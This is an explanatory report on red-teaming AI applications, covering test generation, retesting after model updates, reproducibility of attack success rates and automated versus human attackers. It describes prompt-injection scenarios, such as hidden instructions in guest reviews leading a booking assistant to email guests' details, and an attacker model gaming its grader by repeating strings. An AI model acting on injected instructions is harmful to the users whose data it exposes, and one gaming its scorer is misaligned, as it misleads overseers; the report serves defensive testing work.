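Testers have good reason to try a successful attack on other applications, but they can't assume that an attack that fails on one will fail on the rest. An injection may fail to steal data from a customer-service agent simply because the agent can't send email, and it might still work on an assistant that can. The severity of an attack can also differ between applications. An injection that changes the style of a story in the writing assistant might remove an allergy from a patient's summary in a medical application.

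Results sometimes carry over between languages. Microsoft used only English in the later stages of training its Phi-3.5 models, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It tested the models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks transferred "surprisingly well" from English to the other three. If results in one language held for all five in the 24,000-combination example, the company could drop 19,200 combinations.

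Singapore's 2026 exercise showed that it would be risky to assume this for every language. Chinese, Spanish and Dutch have plenty of training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less of it need further study. Political and cultural differences can also change what counts as harm, so a translated test may measure the wrong thing. A company could test a sample of combinations in each language and skip the rest only where the results closely match those in English.

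### Generating tests for a new application

Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, tried to make it easier to write tests for a new product. They argued that datasets from earlier human exercises are hard to adapt to new applications, so their method at Google reuses the procedure for writing prompts instead of the prompts themselves. It has four steps:

1. **Define the problem.** The developers choose the dimensions that matter, such as harms, regions or types of text. For each one, they ask a language model for a list of examples, such as common topics of hate speech or the administrative regions of Mexico.
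2. **Set the scope.** They remove irrelevant entries and decide how many prompts to devote to each of the rest.
3. **Generate the prompts.** Software takes entries from the different lists and has a language model write a prompt that combines them.
4. **Review the dataset.** Each prompt keeps labels for the entries that produced it, so the developers can check coverage without paying people to label everything.

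Radharapu and colleagues demonstrated this on an imaginary product that writes English text for users all over the world. Its developers' main concern was that people would use it to get information about dangerous or illegal activities. AART combined activities such as credit card fraud with regions and with formats such as stand-up comedy and Wikipedia articles, and produced 3,269 prompts. The researchers then searched these and several older datasets for relevant keywords:

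| Dataset | Prompts | Mention a dangerous activity | Mention a text format | Mention a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues (human) | 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Xu and colleagues (human) | 2,361 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Ganguli and colleagues (human) | 38,961 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Adapted earlier automated method | 3,899 | 21.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| AART | 3,269 | 38.4% | 14.8% | 41.0% |

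AART's advantage is unsurprising, since it generated its prompts to combine these features and the crowdworkers didn't know about the imaginary product. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the prompts would make an application fail, but it supports the narrower claim that attacks people wrote for one purpose can be a poor test of a product with a different purpose. A developer who reused the older datasets might see few failures and underestimate the risk.

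Radharapu and colleagues examined 120 of the prompts and judged 92.5 percent of them useful for adversarial testing. Coverage was uneven, with five regions accounting for 53.4 percent of the region keywords and 13 text formats appearing in only one prompt each. The researchers left the lists unedited for the demonstration, though they call human review critical in real use. They also expect that finding rare problems will require human experts.

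AART depends on developers choosing the right dimensions. A hospital that listed harms, regions and types of question but forgot instructions hidden in referral letters could generate thousands of prompts without testing for such instructions.

Later methods revise attacks rather than only writing a fixed list of prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses software to rewrite an attack as different kinds of people might phrase it. Adding these personas raised the attack success rate, especially when the software generated them dynamically. *SIRAJ* (2025) writes tests for agents that use tools. When a test fails to cause the intended harm, a model uses the record of the agent's actions to revise the test, for example by adding urgency or a claim of authority. The revision must keep the original risk and sequence of tool calls. Otherwise, the software could switch to an easier failure and leave the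 original risk untested.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that takes a goal in plain language and writes attacks for it, including goals absent from its training. This could suit a company whose product has an unusual forbidden outcome, but the company would still need a way to judge success by the time it runs the attacks. For the patient summariser, this would require knowing which facts a doctor can't do without, and providing that knowledge could take more work than writing the attacks.

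ASSERT, an open-source framework that Microsoft (2026) announced in June, is perhaps the closest successor to AART. The developer describes in plain language how the application should and should not behave. According to the project's website, *ASSERT*, the software turns the description into a taxonomy of behaviours, writes scenarios that cover it, runs them on the target and gives a verdict with evidence for each. With AART, developers had to run the tests and judge the results themselves. But ASSERT won't write tests for a rule that the team didn't think to include in the description.

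### Organisations without a red team

A small company with one application has far fewer combinations to test, but it may have nobody to test them. The same ten harms, five languages, four types of user and six types of attack make 1,200 combinations, which would take two person-years to test in full. A pairwise design would need at least 60 conversations. One person could hold them in six hours, or hold each one 30 times in 180 hours. Most small companies could find that much time, but they may not know which harms and attacks to test.

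Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build products such as banking chatbots and call-centre summarisers. Their test sets were often informal and specific to one application. Teams with customer-facing products worried about irrelevant questions, because users will try anything. Some teams had to follow a client's rules, such as never mentioning a competitor, which no general safety test would include. Teams that lacked the expertise to test for harmful or abusive content sometimes relied on outside vendors. One practitioner had spent two months adjusting a prompt before the team "just had to settle". Five interviews can't represent an industry, but they suggest that many teams test whatever comes to mind and stop when they run out of time.

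Lee and Kahng built a tool to make this more systematic. It proposes messages that the application's instructions don't clearly cover and shows how the model responds. If the reply is wrong, the developer explains why, and the tool generates similar cases to label. The developer then revises the instructions and compares the old and new replies, while the labelled cases stay in a growing test set. In a study, 16 participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one. These results are promising for rules that a developer can recognise and explain, but they don't show that someone without security training could find an injection hidden in a document.

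A company can also hire outsiders to search for failures and then have its own engineers maintain the resulting tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends separating the search for failures from the work of turning selected ones into permanent tests. In regulated industries, the test records can help the company show that its product is safe.

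Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 partly for this purpose. It builds on PyRIT and supplies attacks and ways to evaluate them, while the application's engineers connect their agent and write down what it should and shouldn't do. They can run a test several times and require, for example, safe behaviour in at least 80 percent of runs. That threshold might be acceptable for an assistant that occasionally recommends a rival's product but far too low for one that reports penicillin allergies, so engineers have to choose their own. RAMPART is most mature for indirect injections and offers less help to a company that worries mainly about bad medical advice.

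Ready-made attacks usually need to be adapted somewhat to each application. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that tests of a banking application should be about banking and finance. Someone who knows the business has to write or check these tests, even if the attack techniques come from a free toolkit.

Simplifying the product is often the cheapest way to reduce testing. Microsoft traces the most expensive safety failures to early design mistakes, such as giving an agent a tool without considering what could go wrong. If the patient summariser can't send messages or open web links, an attacker can't use it to email a patient's record to a stranger, and the hospital can drop the tests for that attack in every language.

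## Why tests must be repeated and are hard to repeat

A red team's result describes one version of an application on the days when people attacked it. Suppose testers spend a week trying to make a hotel's booking assistant reveal other guests' reservations, and fail. Several kinds of change could make that result out of date:

- The developer moves the assistant to a newer model, perhaps because the provider has retired the old one.
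- Someone edits the instructions to make the assistant more accommodating toward guests who have lost their confirmation number, which also helps impostors.
- The assistant gains a tool, such as the ability to send email, or a new source of data, such as guest reviews that may contain hidden instructions.
- The developer loosens a filter because it was blocking harmless questions.
- Somebody publishes a new jailbreak. The assistant is the same as before, but more people now know how to break it.

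*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event, especially if the application can use tools or read private data. It also recommends checking new documents for planted instructions and wrong access permissions. But it lists red teaming that accounts for updates as an open problem, so developers have no established method to follow.

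### How often models change

Developers can choose when to edit their own instructions, but not when the provider retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models that the company retired in 2026. It switched off one of them, Opus 4.1, exactly a year after the model's version date of 5 August 2025. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before the retirement date.

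OpenAI's list of deprecated models has 34 entries with shutdown dates between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. Many are speech or image models, but the list also includes GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised versions, while previews may get only two weeks. Dates can also slip. OpenAI's earlier *Deprecation notice* gave 23 July 2026 as the last day for one version of a speech model, but the newer list gives January 2027.

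New models are released faster than old ones are retired. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a list kept by volunteers, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November. A customer can skip some releases but must eventually move to a newer model.

Moving to a newer model can make an application easier to attack. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with two automated attacks on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded in 5.76 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5, and 8.19 percent on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. About two thirds of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from one of the two attacks, which rewords each request once to make it persuasive, without seeing the model's reply. Its success rate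 rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent.

Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker could explain some of the increase. But it doesn't easily explain why requests that endangered children became less successful. The success rate of those requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent with the other attack, which searches through many rewordings. The update apparently made the model safer in one area and less safe in several others. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found that updates to the GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently make them harder to attack.

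### What retesting costs

Suppose a company has 20 applications, each one changes 12 times a year, and a retest takes 40 hours. Retesting after every change would take:

20 × 12 × 40 = 9,600 hours a year

This is about 5.3 person-years at 1,800 hours per year, or roughly four times what the previous section's risk-ranked plan for 20 applications needed for one round of conversations.

If a conversation takes six minutes and judging it takes 12, the team can finish only about 133 conversations in forty hours. By the 3/n formula, 133 failed attacks in a row are still compatible with an attack success rate of 2.3 percent.

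The work also arrives unevenly. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If all 20 of the company's applications had used that model, it would have had 61 days to do 800 hours of testing, more than two people could do full time. Any repairs and further tests would have had to fit into the same period.

### Testing only what changed

A company can save most of this time by matching each retest to the change. The hours in this table are assumptions, but they show how the savings arise:

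| Change | Times a year | What the team retests | Hours each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 2 | Everything | 40 |
| Edited instructions | 4 | The rules that the edit affects, plus a small sample of the others | 8 |
| New tool or data source | 2 | Misuse of the tool, and injections through the data | 16 |
| Changed filter | 1 | Attacks that it should block and harmless requests that it shouldn't | 12 |
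| Newly published attack | 3 | That attack, on the worst few harms | 4 |

Each application now needs 168 hours a year instead of 480. All 20 need 3,360 hours, or about 1.9 person-years.

To choose these tests, the team has to predict what a change will affect, and such predictions are unreliable for language models. An instruction to sound warmer might also make the hotel assistant less willing to refuse a guest. Based on Franco's results, a company that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and retested only child safety would have seen an improvement and missed the new weakness to persuasion.

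A new feature can also make an old weakness more serious. Suppose the hotel assistant already reads guest reviews, and testers know that an instruction hidden in a review can make it add a silly sentence to its replies. They rate this as harmless. The developer then lets the assistant send email, and the team tests the new tool only by asking for improper messages in the chat. Nobody tests whether an instruction in a review could make the assistant email a guest's details to a stranger. The team should test each new tool with every existing data source, but then the number of tests grows with each addition.

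Some relevant changes may not look like changes to the product. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three fixed attacks on seven models and varied only each model's running state. In 18 of the 21 model-attack combinations, the model was easier to attack in at least one alternative state than in its default state. Comparing several alternatives with a single default makes such a result more likely by chance, but the differences were often large. Testing a model only in its default state can therefore make it seem safer than it is.

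### Why a second exercise gives different results

A second exercise won't produce the same findings as the first even if nothing about the target changes, partly because models choose their words with some randomness. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sent each jailbreak prompt to a model ten times and had a grader score the replies from 0 to 1. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score, so a tester who tried one of them only once could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success.

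Chance also affects the totals. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of making the target fail, an exercise of 300 independent attempts will find six failures on average, but anything from two to 11 would be unremarkable. Suppose one exercise finds nine failures and the next finds three. The drop is only weak evidence that the product has improved, because when two equal exercises find 12 failures in total, chance alone will produce a split at least this uneven about 15 percent of the time.

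Testers could once reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic's newer models reject any value other than the default, and version 2026-10-21 of its API removed the setting. Testers who need a stable estimate for these models must send each prompt many times.

Testers vary even more than models do. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) attributes some of the difficulty in reproducing results to differences in skill, motivation and strategy. About 50 of the 324 workers in Ganguli's study made most of the attempts, so a second exercise might produce quite different findings if a few of them didn't take part. Bringing back the same people doesn't solve the problem, because they remember what worked. They may find the old failures in minutes and report more failures per hour, even though the product is no weaker.

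*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* recommends methods from human-subjects research, including large enough samples, standard procedures and designs in which each participant works under every condition. To learn whether an update helped, a developer could have the same testers attack the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which is which. Each tester's skill would then affect both results. This only works while testers can access both versions. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies", although it preserves the weights and hopes to make the models available again.

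Exercises also include steps that nobody writes down. A tester at an in-person event might ask whether a rude poem counts as a failure, and the organiser's answer could lead half the room to try similar prompts. Feffer and colleagues point out that published reports may omit such conversations.

If the purpose of a second exercise is to find new failures, different testers with different ideas are an advantage. They become a problem when a company compares the two results and mistakes a difference caused by the testers for a change in the product.

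### How much the instructions matter

Organisers can control the instructions they give testers, but they rarely know what effect those instructions have. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them on manual red teaming, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways. Some organisers gave testers a broad goal such as "make the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk, divided into categories. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts, and one exercise limited messages to 30 words.

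To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers took five real instruction sheets from manual exercises by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and KAIST, a Korean university. A language model rewrote each sheet for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. A second copy of the same model followed each set to write 100 attacks. An automated method then refined these attacks against each of five open-weight target models. The attack method, attacker and grader stayed the same.

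The design produced 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. The raw success rates were:

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in more detail / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

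The medium-length and moderately detailed instructions did worst. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the instructions' other properties, the target, the harm and the original sheet. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they included definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may trigger refusals.

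For physical harm and loss of autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm it was highest when the instructions gave a specific example. Results for GLM-5.2, the largest target, point to a possible reason. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 percent when they named the manufacture of a particular poison, presumably because the model's developer had guarded that topic heavily.

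The results for harm and detail are the most reliable, because the researchers varied both deliberately. They didn't vary examples or definitions separately from the rest of the sheet. Only the Anthropic and AISI sheets had examples, and AISI's was also by far the longest and one of the two with definitions. Five sheets are too few to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of everything else those two sheets had in common. The main patterns reappeared when a stronger model wrote the instructions and attacks, but that model started from the same five sheets.

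Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as which system it tests. This may be less true for commercial products. The study's five main targets came from only two model families and probably differed less from one another than products with separate filters and tools do.

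More importantly, the simulated attackers were all models, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about people. A model tends to follow its instructions closely and can react to small changes in wording, while an experienced tester might skim them, ask a question and then try attacks that had worked before. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace research with human participants. Ganguli's crowdworkers never asked for harmful code, which their instructions didn't mention. This is only a weak hint that wording affects people too, because everyone in that study received the same instructions.

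### When two success rates can be compared

A company that has tested a product twice will want to compare the success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for this comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each estimate must be accurate (measurement validity). They compare violating the first condition to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other, which would be an unfair comparison however large the trial.

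Suppose testers have ten forbidden requests for a tax-advice chatbot and try each one five times. Six of the 50 attempts succeed, spread over five of the requests. The success rate is 12 percent if the team counts attempts and 50 percent if it counts requests that succeeded at least once. The developer then updates the chatbot, and the team repeats the test:

| | Successful attempts (out of 50) | Requests with at least one success (out of 10) |
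|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 6 (12%) | 5 (50%) |
| After the update | 10 (20%) | 2 (20%) |

The update made the chatbot worse by one rule and better by the other. Both rules are legitimate. Counting attempts is more informative if most users will ask once, while counting requests is more informative about an attacker who will keep trying. But a report that used the first rule before the update and the second afterwards would show an increase from 12 to 20 percent that didn't measure the update's effect.

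Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published research. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests, compared with 31 percent for an established attack. But the new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the established one had a single try at the end. If a single try has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98 percent chance of at least one success, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

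They then ran their own experiment on the same family of models. At most settings, a single try succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Raising the temperature barely changed this average, but some requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of success. Over 49 tries, those small chances added up, so more requests succeeded at least once. In another test, they repeated unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded on 83 percent of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model. The two tests used different graders, but the small gap suggests that much of the apparent effectiveness of elaborate jailbreaks can come from trying repeatedly.

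Two success rates can follow the same counting rule and still be poor measurements, for example because some of the requests may not be harmful. One dataset treated a request for tips on using adult dating apps as forbidden. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the dataset's ten political requests against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable. A model that answers the last two is behaving correctly, but its answers are counted as successful attacks.

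Two equally safe models can also look different when the same grader is used for both, if it makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50 percent of the time on both models and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first model, it recognises 76 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46 percent. On the second, those figures are 90 and 30 percent, which gives a measured rate of 60 percent.

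In Franco's study, the comparison between models depended on how successful attacks were counted. When at least four of the five graders had to confirm a success, Fable 5.1 was easier to attack than Opus 4.8 (8.19 percent compared with 5.76). When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to attack (10.39 percent compared with 9.91). Fable 5 was the hardest to attack under every rule, but partly because it gave no reply to 44 percent of the attempts. The search-based attack succeeded in 5.0 percent of all attempts on Fable 5 and 8.8 percent on Fable 5.1. Among attempts that received a reply, the rates were closer, at 9.7 and 12.1 percent.

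Even a benchmark designed for comparison can have these problems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that choices unrelated to the attacks could affect the results of its earlier versions, making it hard to tell differences between systems from differences in the evaluation. A manual exercise involves even more such choices because it has no fixed list of prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. A transcript of the hotel assistant giving a guest's address to a stranger is evidence of a problem, however many attempts it took. The developer can fix the problem without knowing whether the attack succeeds 1 percent or 10 percent of the time.

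### Replaying old attacks

The easiest test to repeat is an attack that has already worked. Software developers save the input that caused a failure and run it again after every change, which they call a regression test. A red team can do the same with its successful prompts. If it has 200 saved attacks and runs each ten times after an update, software can collect the 2,000 replies overnight. If an automatic grader clears all but 5 percent of them, a person has 100 left to read, which takes 20 hours at 12 minutes each. The team can run the same attacks on every version, so the results are easier to compare than those of two manual exercises.

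Saved conversations are harder to reuse than single prompts. The fourth message of an old attack may answer a question that doesn't appear in the new model's output. If the new model refuses at the second message, the rest of the script makes no sense, whereas a human tester would try a different approach. When the attack targets an agent, the team also has to restore the starting data before each replay.

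The tools also need maintenance. OpenAI planned to shut down its service for running such evaluations on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. Customers who had built test collections in the old service had to transfer them to keep using them.

Even if every old attack fails when replayed, the weakness may remain, because the developer may have blocked only the exact wording. In Franco's study, fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates succeeded in no more than 0.2 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The attack that searched through rewordings succeeded in 8.5 and 5.0 percent respectively, usually within its first one or two steps. A saved attack from the same product should be a better test than a generic template, but it also can't respond to a refusal, whereas real attackers do, including against published defences.

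Replaying old attacks is most useful as a first check, because it can find a problem without taking any of the testers' time. If none of the old attacks work, people still have to look for variations, starting with the failures that would do the most damage.

### What to record, and why companies keep some of it secret

Someone who wants to repeat an exercise needs much more than the successful prompts:

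| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, application instructions, tools, data and filters | Nobody can tell which product the result describes |
| Model settings and the number of tries at each request | Another team may count successes differently |
| Instructions to testers, including later clarifications | Different wording may send testers toward different failures |
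| Testers' skills, pay, hours and earlier experience with the target | A change of staff may look like a change in safety |
| Every attempt in order, including failures | Nobody can calculate a rate or see how testers learned |
| The rule for success, the grader's version and every verdict | Nobody can recalculate the result under another rule |

Many studies don't keep detailed enough logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available logs were too coarse for the comparison they wanted. Franco kept each grader's verdict on every attempt it judged, and could then show how the ranking changed with the number of votes required. Detailed logs take little extra effort to collect during a test but are often impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

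Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions that produced it. They found that some researchers published their full prompts, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A jailbreak that still works could help malicious users, and they might learn which questions to ask from detailed instructions about weapons. A full description of the target could also reveal trade secrets or the exact position of its filters. Conversations may contain personal data. Feffer and colleagues face the same dilemma, so they don't publish their raw attacks and replies but offer them on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers.

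Where a company can't release its exact instructions, they recommend describing them along the 13 dimensions from their review, such as length, examples, definitions of harm and time limits. These descriptions would help readers judge whether two exercises are roughly similar, and most of the information would be little use to an attacker. But they wouldn't let anyone repeat the exercise. Two instruction sheets could both be short, include examples and focus on privacy, while one covers password resets and the other covers hidden text in documents. To repeat the test properly, an outside evaluator would need confidential access to the full instructions and logs, and to a version of the product that still runs.

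## What automated attackers can take over from people

A saved attack can't respond when the target refuses it, but an automated attacker can. Software, usually a second language model, takes the tester's place and repeats four steps:

1. The attacking model proposes an attack that serves a goal somebody has given it.
2. The target replies or, if it is an agent, acts.
3. A grader scores the result.
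4. The attacking model reads the reply and the score, then revises the attack or tries a different one.

Suppose the hotel from the earlier example wants to know whether an instruction hidden in a guest review could make its booking assistant email a guest's address to a stranger. A person first has to build a copy of the assistant with invented guests, mark the part of the review that the attacker may write, and write a program that looks for addresses in the outgoing mail. The automated attacker can then run all night, saving the hours a person would spend thinking up attempts, typing them, waiting for replies and reading refusals. A person still has to check the successes it reports and fix the assistant.

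*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) credits Perez and colleagues with pioneering the use of language models to red-team other language models, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), the cost of human testing drove this work, and early attackers were either ordinary models given a suitable prompt or models trained on narrow goals in a few settings.

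Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also measured what the fourth step contributes. They gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target and compared making independent attempts with reading each result and editing the attack before the next try. Editing succeeded on more test cases, and its advantage was greatest when the attacker had many queries.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If the grader reports only success or failure, the attacker gets no signal about whether it is getting closer, so *The Attacker Moves Second* added a critic model that scored each attack from 1 to 10. But an attacker will exploit any gap between the score and what the researchers want. In one experiment, the attacker had to make a model print a particular phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times because models tend to echo repeated text. This raised its score without showing anything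 useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### When people were clearly ahead

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people who attacked over several messages could still get past the defences of the day. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites this work as evidence of human creativity, and describes the automated attacks available at the time as slow, expensive and routinely worse than human experts. One well-known method, GCG, sent the target 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

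Both attackers and targets have changed a lot since then, so the 2024 result is mainly of historical interest. Later comparisons are more favourable to automation, but most are less direct than they appear from their headline numbers.

### A contest in which people chose their method

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacks on protected AI systems. Users solve a challenge by obtaining a secret string, through a chat window or with a program. The site belongs to Dreadnode, an AI security company that develops automated attack tools. Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

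Fewer than 2 percent of individual attempts succeeded, but many users kept going until they solved the challenge. The table below counts one person's work on one challenge as one effort:

| Method | Efforts | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Any automation (the previous two rows together) | 347 | 69.5% |

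The difference between 69.5 percent for automated attacks and 47.6 percent for manual ones is large, but users chose their own method. A visitor who typed three messages and lost interest counts as a manual failure, while someone who wrote a program had already decided to spend time on the task. People who can write such programs may also be better attackers. But users' choices could have made automation look worse too, because many people probably turned to a program only after failing by hand. That might explain why mixed efforts did worse than purely automated ones, even though Mulla and colleagues recommend combining the two.

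The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated from the number, speed and regularity of the messages. They had two language models examine the sessions that seemed possibly automated, and one flagged 580 while the other flagged 881. Sessions with ten requests or fewer were initially labeled "manual" and those with more than 1,000 "automated", so the labels partly reflect how persistent the attacker was.

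Persistence alone could explain much of automated attackers' advantage. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The automated figure can't be right for the whole dataset, because 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the dataset's total. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 8 percent of the time in 8 attempts and about 52 percent of the time in 72.

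Automated attackers can keep trying long after most people would give up. In one run against a chatbot connected to a cinema's database, the program kept varying its request for a hidden table until the 614th attempt worked. In another challenge, a person needed only 12 attempts because they thought of presenting the request as a riddle game.

Manual solutions were also faster when they worked, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe this as a 5.2-fold advantage, but 11.6 divided by 1.5 is about 7.7. The ratio is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on the same problem. People solve easy challenges by hand before they think of writing a program, so the automated times come disproportionately from hard ones.

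The comparisons of single challenges are even less reliable. The paper reports that automated solutions to the cinema challenge took 82 minutes and manual ones took 167, but its results table lists no manual solution to that challenge. Several other challenges had only one or two automated solutions. The Crucible data therefore support the modest claim that determined people with programs solve more puzzles than typical visitors without them. They can't be used to estimate how many failures a company's own testers would find if they switched to automated attacks.

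### Minutes for models and months for people

On Crucible, people wrote the attack programs. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) had language models carry out the whole attack. It tested 12 models on 70 Crucible challenges, usually running each model ten times per challenge. The models received the same instructions as human visitors and could write and run code for up to 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9 percent of all its runs.

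Dawson and colleagues claim that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. For example, Claude solved the "turtle" challenge in 8.9 minutes, while the paper gives a human time of 1,296.5 hours. For "brig1", which no model solved, the human time is 2,439.9 hours.

The human times in *AIRTBench* can't plausibly be hours of work. At 40 hours a week, 1,296.5 hours would be 32 weeks on one puzzle, and 2,439.9 hours would be 61. The Crucible study, which also reported averages of hundreds or thousands of hours for some challenges, measured the time from a person's first message to the successful one, including any breaks. The *AIRTBench* times look like the same kind of measurement, so they probably include long breaks too.

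Average solve times can be misleading. On Crucible, half of all successful manual efforts took 1.5 minutes or less, yet the average manual time for most challenges was tens or hundreds of hours. A few people who return after a long absence can greatly raise an average, especially when few people have solved the challenge. Only four of the 69 people who tried "turtle" had solved it when Dawson and colleagues collected their data.

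The models' times also leave out failed runs. Claude solved "turtle" in one run out of ten, so a user would normally have had to pay for several failures before a success. Claude's successful runs used an average of 15,100 tokens and its failed ones 86,800. Nine average failures and one average success add up to about 796,000 tokens, which would cost about $8 at an assumed price of $10 per million. That is still far less than a specialist would cost at $100 an hour, even for half a day's work.

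People solved some challenges that the models did not. Of the 444 people who tried "extractor2", 99 solved it, but no model did. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well succeed. Still, the result shows that a model's failure to find a weakness in a product was poor evidence that people would fail too.

### The same 29 scenarios

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tested the same defences against human attackers and an automated one. More than 500 people entered its contest. The automated attacker used an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote promising earlier attacks, and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. In 29 scenarios, the people and the automated attacker both attempted an indirect prompt injection in the same agent task, with the same model and defence.

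| Attacker | Scenarios with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The participants as a group got a perfect score, clearly beating the program. But the best individual was only about two scenarios ahead of it, and the program beat the other two people who tried every scenario. For a company that can hire only one tester, the individual results are more informative than the group's score.

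The researchers give several reasons to be careful when comparing the program with people. Up to a few hundred people attempted each scenario, while the program had a single run that could easily get stuck. They think several independent runs would have improved its score. People's effort also varied between scenarios, and their skills ranged from expert to almost none. Averaging all the human attempts would make people look weak, because a beginner who keeps submitting the same bad idea can make more attempts than an expert.

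The number of attempts isn't a fair measure of effort. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries and the program needed 800, but a program can send 800 queries in less time than a person needs to write 50 good attacks. The two sides also had different information. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence they faced. When the defence was a filter, the program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which indicated when its attacks were getting close to succeeding.

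The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 each, plus the organisers' time. The researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the study doesn't show how cheaply a program could have found the same failures.

The program's advantage over a fixed list of attacks was much clearer. The benchmark's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, whereas the program's search worked in 75 percent of cases. A company that reruns a list of old prompts after each update could therefore learn a lot from an automated attacker, even one that is less effective than the best human attackers.

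### Three hours instead of weeks

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, Dreadnode, May 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs the tests itself. The operator explains in ordinary language what to look for, and the agent selects from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It then runs the attacks and writes a report.

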